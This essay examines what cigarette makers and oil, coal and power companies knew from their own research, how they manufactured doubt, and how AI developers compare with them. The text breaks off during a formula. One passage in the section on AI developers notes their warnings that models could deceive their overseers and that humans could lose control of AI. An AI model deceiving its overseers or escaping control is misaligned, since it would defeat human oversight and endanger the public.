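# What tobacco and fossil fuel companies knew, how they manufactured doubt, and how far AI developers resemble them

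## The two industries, their harms and the terms used

The tobacco industry makes and sells cigarettes. The fossil fuel industry extracts and sells coal, oil and gas, and the power companies that burn these fuels share much of its history. Both industries sell products that do serious harm in ordinary use. Cigarette smoke causes lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. The historian Robert Proctor estimates in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that it killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and warms the climate. People inside some of these companies understood the danger early, but the companies spent decades encouraging the public to doubt it and lobbying against regulation.

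Whether a company knew "early" depends on what everyone else knew at the time, so the dates of the independent science come first.

### Smoking, 1939 to 1964

In 1900 the medical literature contained only about 140 cases of lung cancer. By the 1930s surgeons were seeing it often and arguing about why. Ochsner and DeBakey (1939), in *Primary Pulmonary Malignancy*, listed influenza, war gas and car exhaust among the current theories, but thought smoking was "probably a responsible factor" because inhaled smoke irritates the lining of the airways for years. Their paper was about removing diseased lungs, and they had no comparison group to support this opinion. That same year Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of the same ages, and found 3 non-smokers among the patients and 14 among the healthy men.

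Epidemiologists call Müller's design a case-control study. They ask people with a disease and similar people without it about their past. Five epidemiological studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared in 1950. For the best-known British one, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) sent interviewers into twenty London hospitals. For each lung cancer patient, the interviewers also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 0.3% were non-smokers, against 4.2% of the 649 men without it. The gap looks small because nearly every man in the wards had smoked, so the proportion of heavy smokers is more informative. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of those without it. In the United States, Ernst Wynder, a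 medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had just found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 14.6% of other hospital patients.

Doll and Hill then tested other explanations for their result. Interviewers did not seem to have drawn heavier smoking histories out of patients they believed had lung cancer, because 209 of those patients turned out not to have it, and their smoking matched that of the other patients without the disease. The disease could not have made people smoke, because the smoking came first. Doll and Hill also considered whether some third factor caused both, but they could imagine nothing that would lead people to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, give them a tumour. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. They also reported that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than patients who did not,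 which was hard to reconcile with this conclusion.

Many colleagues held back. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) recounts that their "great reluctance" surprised Doll. One obstacle was that most researchers knew of no substance in tobacco smoke that caused cancer. (Angel Roffo in Argentina had identified some, but published mainly in German and Spanish.) In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger collected tar from a smoking machine, mixed it with acetone and painted it on the backs of mice three times a week. Of 81 mice, 44.4% developed skin cancer, according to the Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout*. Graham told reporters that the experiments had proved the case "beyond any doubt". Time quoted him that November in *Beyond Any Doubt*, but cautioned that skin cancer in a mouse is not the same as lung cancer in a man.

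From 1954, evidence also came from cohort studies, which follow smokers and non-smokers forward in time and so don't rely on sick people's memories. In one study of about 180,000 older men, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers, according to the US Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). In 1957 the Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, declared that the evidence pointed to a causal link.

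Histories of how smoking was linked to lung cancer usually end with the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. Surgeon General Luther Terry invited nominations for his advisory committee from medical bodies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, and accepted only people who had taken no earlier stand on tobacco. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. To judge whether smoking caused disease, they asked whether the studies agreed, how strong the link was, how specific it was to the disease, whether the smoking came first, and whether the link fitted with other knowledge. Across seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee rejected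 two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, because the company had compared the workers with the general population, which is less healthy than people fit enough to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the thinner data for women pointed the same way. It was timid about nicotine, calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction.

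Proctor calls the 1964 report an anticlimax because the evidence had already settled the question by the end of the 1950s. Yet only a third of American doctors polled in 1960 said that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. The share of the American public who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The best-informed scientists, the government, ordinary doctors and the public thus accepted the harm several years apart.

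### Carbon dioxide, 1896 to 1988

The climate sequence starts earlier than the tobacco one and runs more slowly. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, was the first to calculate how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth's surface. He wanted to explain the ice ages and regarded climate as a hobby, according to the NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*. He used an energy budget, in which the heat reaching the ground has to balance the heat leaving it. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by five or six degrees Celsius.

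It was still unclear whether carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere, and many scientists supposed that the oceans would absorb most of it. The American chemist Charles Keeling began measuring it continuously on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in 1958, and in 1960 he reported that its concentration was rising from year to year.

In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. The report dealt mostly with sewage, farm waste and other ordinary pollution, but its 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide warned President Johnson that continued burning of fossil fuels would "almost certainly cause significant changes" and could harm people, according to Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later*. Johnson thought the report was of enough general interest to release to the public, according to Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science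 Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, and the government printer sold copies for $1.25. From then on, oil companies could learn of the danger without doing their own research.

By the late 1970s computer models of the climate were predicting substantial warming, and the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the models could be trusted. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney answered that the models' projections were consistent with known physics. Its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. In 1988 two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science for governments.

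The evidence of harm emerged in a different order for each industry, which matters for judging the companies. Doctors had counted the deaths before they agreed that smoking caused them. Climate scientists understood the cause first and forecast the harm, and in 1979 nobody had yet distinguished man-made warming from natural variation in the temperature record. A cigarette maker who accepted the evidence in the late 1950s therefore knew that customers were dying, while an oil executive who accepted the Charney estimate in 1979 knew of a well-founded prediction with a wide margin of error.

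### Foreknowledge, manufactured doubt and honest disagreement

Foreknowledge is what a company's own staff or advisers had concluded about a product's harm before the public or regulators accepted it. It can come from published research. A company chemist who read Doll and Hill in 1950 and was convinced had foreknowledge, because most doctors were not yet convinced. It can also be the view of only some of the staff. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) points out that tobacco companies still maintained in 1999 that the hazards of smoking were unproven, while some of their scientists privately thought otherwise.

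Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a party spreads deliberately while privately accepting the evidence, or creates by selecting evidence to hide what the whole of it shows. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) define it similarly in *The science of spin*, based on the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts. They compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide maker and a think tank that played down climate change, and listed 28 tactics. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable people, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and influenced government. The list shows what to look for, but it is less useful for telling manufactured doubt from ordinary doubt, because Goldberg and Vandenberg chose cases that were already notorious and did not check how often honest scientists use some of the same tactics, such as attacking study designs,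 which is routine in science.

Honest disagreement is dispute among people who say publicly what they believe privately and disclose who pays them. Smoking research had plenty of it. Hamer and Woodhouse (1956), in *Biological Tests for Carcinogenic Action of Tar from Cigarette Smoke*, repeated the mouse-painting work at the University of Birmingham and got no cancers. They published promptly, described their apparatus and explained that they had repeated the work because all the positive evidence had come from one group in one country. Roe, Salaman and Cohen (1959), in *Incomplete Carcinogens in Cigarette Smoke Condensate*, report that several other groups had by then confirmed the original result. A disclosed industry connection is compatible with honest work. The 1959 paper was unfavourable to cigarettes, and it includes an appendix by a chemist at the British tobacco manufacturers' laboratory,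 with the laboratory's address printed under the title.

Three questions do the sorting:

- Does the public statement match the private belief?
- Has someone selected the evidence to hide where it points?
- Is the source of the money hidden?

In an invented example of manufactured doubt, a company sells glue for wooden floors. Its toxicologist writes to the managers that the vapour damages the kidneys of people who lay floors, and the managers order masks for their own factory, which shows that they believe the warning. Six of the eight existing studies found damage. The company gives money to a foundation with a neutral name, which pays a professor, who writes in a newspaper that two studies found no damage and that more research is needed. The article omits the other six studies, and its readers cannot tell who paid for it. This is manufactured doubt even though every sentence in the article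 may be true, and even if the professor is sincere.

Suppose instead that the managers think the six studies used far more vapour than any floor-layer would breathe. They say so under the company's name and cite all eight studies. This is honest disagreement, even though they have money at stake and may well be wrong.

Mixed answers take more care. Hidden funding alone rules out honest disagreement, but it does not prove manufactured doubt, since a company can hide that it is paying for a view it really holds. Private belief is even harder to judge, because people within a company can believe different things. If the toxicologist was sure, the sales director dismissed the warning and the chief executive never read the memo, someone has to decide whose belief counts. It makes sense to check who received the warning, what authority they had, and what they did next.

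### What internal documents can prove

Finding out what a company privately believed usually requires internal documents, such as memos, reports and letters not written for publication. Most of those now available came out through lawsuits, leaks or archives. Without them, historians of both industries would largely have to guess at motives.

The documents are also a skewed sample. Lawyers suing a company look for pages that will win the case, and journalists look for pages that make a story. Both have little use for a memo in which a researcher was unsure, or the minutes of a meeting where nobody raised the subject. The companies skew the sample in the other direction by withholding documents. Goldberg and Vandenberg list the use of lawyer-client confidentiality to conceal a company's involvement as one of the companies' tactics, and the papers withheld this way may be more damaging than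 the public ones. There is no way to calculate how far the two biases offset each other. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that their own findings depended on the literature they chose and that they could not always establish intent.

A document can prove that a particular person wrote a particular thing on a particular date, but it is poor evidence of how many colleagues agreed. A memo that summarises published papers shows that the company was paying attention, while one that reports the company's own experiments may show that it knew something outsiders did not. Large searchable collections, such as the tobacco papers at the University of California, San Francisco, make documents easier to interpret because historians can read the routine pages around a famous one. The fossil fuel record is much thinner, and single memos in it are given more weight than they should be.

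### AI developers

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their models write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, a report on its abilities, test results and known faults. Several of them warn that AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, that models could deceive the people overseeing them, and that humans could lose control of AI altogether. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cigarette makers issued no such warning when faced with the mouse experiments. People still compare the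 industries because AI developers also profit from a product they have reason to think dangerous, pay for much of the research into its risks and lobby over the rules. Their public warnings do not necessarily show what they believe in private, since a company can warn about a distant catastrophe while keeping quiet about a fault in the model it is selling now.

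## What cigarette makers knew from their own research

What cigarette makers privately believed is easier to check than what AI developers believe, because thousands of the cigarette makers' internal documents are now public. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) draws the usual conclusion from them, that the industry had known for decades that its products were carcinogenic and addictive. ASH, a British anti-smoking charity that collected about 1,200 extracts from the documents, dates the industry's knowledge of the cancer link to the 1950s. Both statements are broadly right, but they lump together several companies and several kinds of knowledge.

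### Cancer, 1953 to 1963

The earliest of the famous documents is *Survey of Cancer Research*, a literature review that Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, completed for the company on 2 February 1953. Teague reported no experiments of his own, but he concluded that the published clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. Outside scientists were soon more definite. That November, Time quoted Cornelius Rhoads, research director of a New York cancer centre, as saying that "the underlying medical question is settled". In January 1954, Reynolds and other cigarette makers published the Frank Statement, a newspaper advertisement that told smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

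In the spring of 1958 three British industry scientists, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, toured laboratories in the United States and Canada to learn researchers' views. According to their report, which is among the British American Tobacco (BAT) papers, everyone they met except one Yale pathologist believed that smoking causes lung cancer, in the sense that it is an indispensable link in some chain of events that ends in the disease. The trip produced no new data, but after it BAT could not suppose that informed opinion was evenly divided. In public, its American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, supported an industry research committee whose scientific director, Clarence Little, kept saying that the case was "not proven".

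At about the same time, Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the cigarette maker Rothmans, said in Toronto that the statistical evidence linking lung cancer with heavy smoking could "no longer be refuted", and that most manufacturers opposed or ignored the problem. According to Time's *TOBACCO*, Rothmans was so blunt because it wanted to sell its own filter brand at its rivals' expense. Even so, its example shows that a cigarette maker could concede the link and stay in business.

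On 15 November 1961 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, told the company's research and development committee that his staff had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke, as Kluger recounts in *Ashes to Ashes*. Wakeham thought smoke was better at promoting tumours than at starting them. He proposed work on a "medically acceptable" cigarette. A version with less irritation and less nicotine might take two to five years, but reducing the carcinogens would take seven to ten, because they occurred in practically every class of compound in smoke, often the same classes as the flavour compounds.

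Joseph Cullman, the company's president, often attended Wakeham's monthly seminars and asked many questions, so he was well placed to know this. In 1962 he told shareholders that there was so far "no clinical proof" that smoking caused lung cancer. Kluger calls this calculated wordplay, because ideal proof did not exist and probably never would, but there was a great deal of evidence. In September 1963, Business Week attributed a less defensible claim to an unnamed Philip Morris official, who said that if anyone identified a cancer-causing element in smoke, the company could remove it "by the day after". Two years earlier, Wakeham had listed 42 such elements and estimated that even reducing them could take up to ten years.

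The 1961 memo came out in a liability trial in the 1980s. Philip Morris's lawyers answered that nothing in it showed Wakeham believed these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people, and that their presence in minute amounts was no secret. Kluger asks why, in that case, Wakeham wanted a major research programme to reduce them. One innocent explanation is that a company may want to satisfy critics it thinks mistaken. Wakeham later said that by "medically acceptable" he meant a product that health authorities would concede was low in risk. The memo alone therefore doesn't establish what he believed, but his advice to management in 1963 makes disbelief less plausible. He predicted that the idea of smoke compounds acting together to cause cancer would be "hard to contest", named nitrosamines as a new concern, and warned that emphysema and bronchitis might ultimately cause the industry more trouble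 than lung cancer.

On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo on how the industry should respond to the Surgeon General's coming report. Yeaman himself hoped research would clear cigarette smoke of any part in causing cancer, "but the odds are greatly against success", and he thought some combination of its constituents would probably turn out to promote the disease. The memo also lists harms, including lung cancer, but he introduced the list as what "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say". The commentary in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* overstates this by presenting the list as his own admission.

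Yeaman wanted the industry to stop repeating "not proven", pay for large-scale research into lung cancer, and voluntarily print a warning on the packet. He also said that until the industry took responsibility for research, he would oppose attacking the report or reassuring smokers without evidence. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive* is too cynical in describing the research body he proposed as a way to give the appearance of concern. According to Frontline, executives continued to deny the dangers for more than thirty years.

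### Nicotine and addiction

Yeaman had been reading Project Hippo, a set of rat studies that BAT had commissioned from the Battelle research institute in Geneva. Battelle reported that nicotine increased the release of a stress hormone and limited weight gain, but failed to explain how nicotine acts on the brain. Yeaman concluded, in his best-known words, that "nicotine is addictive" and that his company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". He meant this partly as good news, because if nicotine calmed people and kept them slim, the industry would finally have benefits to cite in reply to the American Cancer Society.

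BAT's scientist Sir Charles Ellis was less sure that nicotine was addictive. In 1962 he called smoking a "habit of addiction" at a company conference, but in May 1963 he told the company's chairman that nicotine, unlike morphine, did not lead to "cumulative addiction".

The Surgeon General's committee received neither the Battelle work nor these opinions. In a cable of 3 July 1963, Yeaman called submitting the research "undesirable", and Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3* treats that cable as the beginning of a cover-up. Peter Rowell, a University of Louisville pharmacologist and an expert witness for the cigarette companies when the US government sued them, offers a different explanation in *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*. He pointed out that two scientists at the British industry's research council had reviewed Project Hippo, found poor controls and badly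 presented data, and advised against any publication. The flaws seem to have been real. But BAT still relied on the work when it was useful, despite judging it too weak to volunteer to the committee. In 1964 Battelle quoted Ellis as saying that BAT had "repeatedly" used the general results to support a positive attitude to nicotine.

The committee called smoking a habit in a chapter titled *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco*, relying on definitions that the World Health Organization had issued in 1957. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, note that the pharmacologist who persuaded the committee to use these definitions had undisclosed ties to the industry. Mars and Ling traced how experts first excluded tobacco from the addictive substances and then, over the following decades, came to include it. The Surgeon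 General declared nicotine addictive in 1988.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covers research and comments on nicotine by staff at BAT and Brown & Williamson from 1962 to 1984. One BAT researcher, C. C. Greig, described tobacco as a cheap and highly effective "drug" and the cigarette as a system for administering it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BAT Researcher Called Tobacco a 'Drug' in Memo*. In public the companies denied that smoking was addictive, and a Tobacco Institute memo gives the legal reason: they could not defend smoking as a "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. As late as 1994, Philip Morris told a federal advisory committee that addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion and that smoking could not be addictive because it did not intoxicate.

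Some Philip Morris scientists did doubt that nicotine fully explained smoking. Elias and colleagues analysed 153 of the company's documents, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s. Slides from 1995 describe nicotine as only one determinant of smoking, alongside psychological and social ones. A 1996 position paper states that classifying nicotine as addicting might be good public health but is not good science. Its main evidence was that nicotine replacement did not work well and that some people smoked lightly for years without becoming dependent. Company scientists later estimated in a review that up to a quarter of all smokers were light smokers of this kind. In 2000 Philip Morris publicly accepted that nicotine was addictive. That year it also set up an internal group of pharmacologists and psychologists, who concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking behavior".

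In 2005 a successor group told senior managers that nicotine alone could cause dependence in 2 to 50 per cent of the people who used it. Elias and colleagues infer that something other than nicotine mainly drove compulsive use in the remaining 50 to 98 per cent. The figure does not support that, because many of those people may not have been compulsive users.

These documents complicate the claim that the companies simply knew, but only for the later years, because they date from 1995 onwards and cannot show what anyone thought in 1963. Philip Morris produced the first of them while it was fighting lawsuits over addiction, and its senior lawyers circulated a similar presentation, so these may be arguments prepared for court. The papers from after 2000 are better evidence of sincere doubt, because by then the scientists were contradicting the company's new public position. The 2005 group accepted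 that smoking was addictive, but the scientists doubted that nicotine fully explained the addiction, as most independent addiction researchers now do.

### Where the companies were ahead

Rowell used the Battelle reports to help argue that the companies knew nothing about nicotine's pharmacology that wasn't in the published literature. If he is right, it is misleading to call their knowledge secret. By the end of 2004 he had earned about $175,000 from tobacco litigation, and the companies' lawyers had supplied most of the documents he read. But the other side had picked out most of those documents as important, so he was not choosing ones that easily fit his argument.

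His evidence on addiction is good. Decades before the trial, a researcher injected 35 volunteers with nicotine and reported in The Lancet that smokers had the same attitude to tobacco as addicts had to their drug. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians described a widespread belief, which most doctors shared, that smoking could become an addictive habit. A review of tobacco research, published in 1961 with industry money and drawing on more than 6,000 references, already covered most of what Battelle found. So when Yeaman called nicotine addictive, 25 years before the Surgeon General did, he was agreeing with some published scientists. He was more convinced than they were, but he had no better data.

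The companies had even less of a lead on the central question about cancer, whether smoking causes it. Teague got his conclusion from journals, and the three British scientists got theirs largely by asking other people. The decisive evidence came from epidemiologists outside the industry.

Wakeham's laboratory had equipment and staff for finding compounds in smoke that few outsiders could match, and by the mid-1960s his department had 500 people. In September 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, asked in *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* (Rodgman, 1962) how the company could plead "not guilty" or "not proven" and still justify withholding data on the composition of smoke because the data might hurt it financially. His question shows that Reynolds was holding back results, but not how much they would have added to what chemists elsewhere already knew.

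The companies' clearest advantage was in cigarette design, because only they combined laboratory work with control of the product and its sales figures. In 1963 a Brown & Williamson researcher compared sales patterns with nicotine levels and thought the two were probably correlated. According to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, the company was already running a programme to obtain "any level of nicotine desired" by genetic means. In 1965 BAT scientists gave a panel of smokers cigarettes whose smoke differed in acidity. How strong the cigarettes seemed to the smokers depended on the amount of chemically free nicotine, not the total amount. Rowell answered that a 1953 textbook had linked less acidic smoke with a stronger taste, and that the lungs absorb more than 90 per cent of inhaled nicotine whatever the acidity. Rowell may well be right about absorption, though the government's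 expert disagreed, but a company's knowledge of which cigarettes its customers would accept was still not public.

Some design research also had a respectable purpose. In 1976 another manufacturer, Lorillard, began looking for ways to raise nicotine relative to tar. Its documents cite advice from health authorities. Independent researchers published the same recommendation, reasoning that smokers who got enough nicotine would inhale less tar.

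In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, scientists at Philip Morris, showed that rats would work for doses of nicotine, though not as hard as for cocaine. Rowell granted that their method was an advance but said the result was already in the literature. DeNoble and Mele also found evidence that acetaldehyde strengthened nicotine's effect. Rowell replied that the rats showed no withdrawal symptoms and so were not dependent, but he cited no earlier publication of the acetaldehyde finding.

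The companies' research put them ahead of outsiders on some questions but not others. On addiction, they were decades ahead of official opinion but not of independent science. Elias and colleagues write that industry research on tobacco has historically been decades ahead of independent science, which greatly overstates the companies' lead on cancer.

### Why private acceptance matters without a lead

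Teague wrote about nicotine again between 1969 and 1973, in memos to Reynolds on the drug's role in the business and on new brands for young smokers. Rowell dismissed the memos as "hypothetical musings" with no data. That is fair as a judgement on pharmacology, but a company's honesty depends on what its people believed, and their opinions are good evidence of that. If, as he argues, scientists had been calling smoking addictive in print for decades, the companies' denials in the 1980s and 1990s cannot have come from ignorance of the literature.

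Jack Henningfield, a nicotine researcher who testified for the government, likewise agreed that Project Hippo's specific findings would not have changed the Surgeon General's opinion in 1964. But he thought it might have made a difference for the committee to learn that the companies themselves assumed nicotine was critical to their product. Rowell disagreed, because the committee already regarded nicotine as decisive in tobacco's effects. Henningfield's argument is stronger on the narrow question of addiction. People give extra weight to a conclusion when it comes from someone with strong reason to resist it, and while the committee was deciding to call smoking a habit, Yeaman had concluded that nicotine was addictive.

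The companies' handling of research is further, weaker evidence of what they believed. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, a study of the Brown & Williamson papers, found that lawyers had steered scientists away from particular lines of research. A company that disbelieved the charges against cigarettes would have had less reason to fear the results, though a cautious lawyer who thought the product safe might still have feared a false positive or a sentence that would sound bad in court. Combined with Yeaman's and Wakeham's own words, this evidence makes it hard to maintain that their two companies innocently disbelieved the charges.

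Smokers heard from the companies, not from The Lancet, and the companies presented themselves as informed while telling smokers that the question was open. Yeaman saw the legal danger in this. He wrote that a jury might accept that a smoker had been negligent in using a product he knew to be dangerous and still blame the company more, because the smoker "was lulled by the seller".

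## What oil, coal and power companies knew about warming

Oil, coal and power companies, like the cigarette makers, first heard of the danger from outside scientists. In 1954, scientists at the California Institute of Technology privately told the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil trade association, that fossil fuels were probably adding carbon dioxide to the air. Keeling began measuring the gas on Mauna Loa four years later.

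### Warnings from outside scientists

In November 1959 the American oil industry marked its hundredth anniversary with a symposium at Columbia University. Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* describes the oil executive Robert Dunlop arriving as a guest of honour. According to Thacker (2021), Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told the audience that rising carbon dioxide was likely to warm the planet and raise sea levels by the end of the century. He wanted other sources of energy to replace fossil fuels.

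Benjamin Franta, a historian of science, found the transcript in a Delaware archive. He argues in The Conversation that the industry's own words show it knew of the risk long before most of the world. The transcript alone is weak evidence for that, because it records what Teller told the executives, not what they thought of it. Teller also championed nuclear power, which gave the executives a reason to discount his advice.

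Frank Ikard, the API's president, discussed *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* at the API's annual meeting in 1965, shortly after President Johnson's science advisers published it. He told members that the advisers expected carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas to alter the Earth's heat balance by 2000, possibly enough to change the climate markedly. Franta's *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* cites the speech from the API's own record of the meeting. Ikard was relaying a public report, not special knowledge, but members had now heard its warning from the head of their own trade association.

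In 1968 the API's own consultants at the Stanford Research Institute also advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. This advice is better evidence of foreknowledge than Teller's speech because the industry had asked for it. Yet by 1980 the API was giving the public false and misleading information about climate change, according to another archival find reported in Franta's *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*.

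Other industries received similar warnings. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* dates awareness to the 1960s at the latest in the coal industry, and to the 1970s at electric utilities, the French oil company Total, General Motors and Ford. In 1966 James Garvey, who headed a coal research company, wrote in the *Mining Congress Journal* that scientists had predicted melting ice caps and flooded coastal cities. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, spoke of the danger at the American utilities' convention in 1968, and Total's company magazine ran an article about it in 1971. These records are less extensive than the oil industry's. They show that the warning was circulating, but an article in a company magazine is poor evidence of what the company's managers believed.

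### Exxon's own research

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, has the best-documented research programme. In July 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, briefed the corporation's Management Committee. He showed a graph published four months earlier by the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell, who projected that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth into a "super-interglacial", a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years.

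Exxon then began using tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the oceans, and hired scientists and mathematicians to improve climate models. According to Inside Climate News, Exxon had a commercial reason to learn how fast the gas was building up, because it would then know how long it had before the build-up could force a move away from fossil fuels.

Roger Cohen, who directed Exxon's theoretical and mathematical sciences laboratory, summarised the modelling in a letter of 2 September 1982. He reported a "clear scientific consensus" on the Charney panel's estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3 °C of warming, give or take 1.5 °C. His group had also tested the best argument against this estimate, which came from Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newell had pointed out that tropical seas had stayed at roughly the same temperature for hundreds of millions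 of years. He suggested that extra heat at the equator mostly evaporates water instead of warming it, which might make global warming much smaller.

Cohen's group put Newell's mechanism into a simple climate model and found that it limited warming near the equator. But greater warming at the poles offset this, and the global average stayed well within the consensus range. Cohen wrote that Exxon had an ethical responsibility to let his group publish, and enclosed a timetable of conferences and papers.

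On 12 November 1982 Exxon's managers received a primer on global warming, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982). Glaser told them they could use it in discussions with outsiders but should not distribute it outside the company. Exxon's staff expected carbon dioxide to double around 2090, and their best estimate was that this would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. They wrote that preventing the warming would require burning far less fossil fuel, and noted that some scientists feared the effects might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure them.

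The primer also said that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and that serious problems were unlikely before the late twenty-first century. It called significant changes in energy use "premature", given the cost to the world's economies.

Their estimate of 1.3 to 3.1 °C was lower than the usual 1.5 to 4.5 °C because they reasoned that if carbon dioxide had a very strong effect, the warming should already have stood out from natural variation, which they put at half a degree either way. This calculation assumed that temperature responds to carbon dioxide at once. But elsewhere in the review they acknowledged that the oceans would delay the response by about 20 years, so the lack of visible warming was weaker evidence for a low figure than their calculation implied.

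Both sides in the later lawsuits quoted these papers selectively. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, by a lawyer for ExxonMobil, lists passages that the Massachusetts attorney general left out when suing the company. Some of its corrections are fair. In 1980 Henry Shaw of Exxon reported a workshop's view that the carbon dioxide problem was "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine". The attorney general cited the memo as if Exxon had likened warming to those disasters. She also attributed a 1979 study to Exxon without disclosing that a summer intern had written it.

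Anderson's complaint about an August 1981 memo by Cohen is weaker. The attorney general had quoted Cohen's warning that the effects could be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the Earth's population, and Anderson objects that Cohen's best guess was "well short of catastrophic". That guess was for 2030, while Cohen was worried about what would come later, so the two views are consistent. Anderson quotes no passage in which an Exxon scientist concluded that carbon dioxide would not warm the Earth, though ExxonMobil's lawyers had good reason to quote one if they knew of one.

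### Shell's report of 1988

A Shell working group finished a confidential study of the greenhouse effect in April 1986, and the company issued it internally in May 1988. In the report, *The Greenhouse Effect*, Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues (1988) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.3 °C, and thought the resulting changes could be larger than any in the past 12,000 years. They mentioned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate and raise the sea by five or six metres. They also included dissenting views, such as one researcher's estimate of only 0.25 °C of warming for the same doubling.

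Jacobs and colleagues expected warming to become detectable around the end of the century, and wrote that by then it "could be too late" for effective countermeasures. They still thought the likely timescale did not call for immediate remedial action. They recommended studying policy and energy options, and wanted the energy industry to help governments develop suitable measures.

Most of the science in Shell's confidential 1988 report, "The Greenhouse Effect", came from published work, which the group cited section by section. Outsiders had less access to its calculations about Shell itself. Shell's researchers calculated that the company's oil, gas and coal accounted for 4% of the world's carbon emissions in 1984, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. A Shell spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were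 authentic. Jelmer Mommers, a journalist at the Dutch outlet De Correspondent, discovered the report, which shows that Shell was commissioning work on the greenhouse effect as early as 1981, according to Climate Files' *1988 Shell Confidential Report "The Greenhouse Effect"*.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Historians had long quoted the words in Exxon's documents, but nobody had systematically checked the numbers until Supran and colleagues did so in 2023. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014. Seven internal memos and five papers contained a total of 16 usable projections of global temperature. Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research. Supran and his coauthor Oreskes disclose that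 they have advised on some lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares.

The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade. Supran and colleagues compared each one with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest, using two methods. The simpler method compared projected and observed warming per decade. This can mislead, because a projection based on good physics will be wrong if people burn more or less fuel than expected, and one based on bad physics can be right by chance.

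The other comparison, which Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, had used on academic models, corrects for this. It relates warming to forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. If carbon dioxide rises from a concentration C to C′, the forcing is

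ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C′/C)

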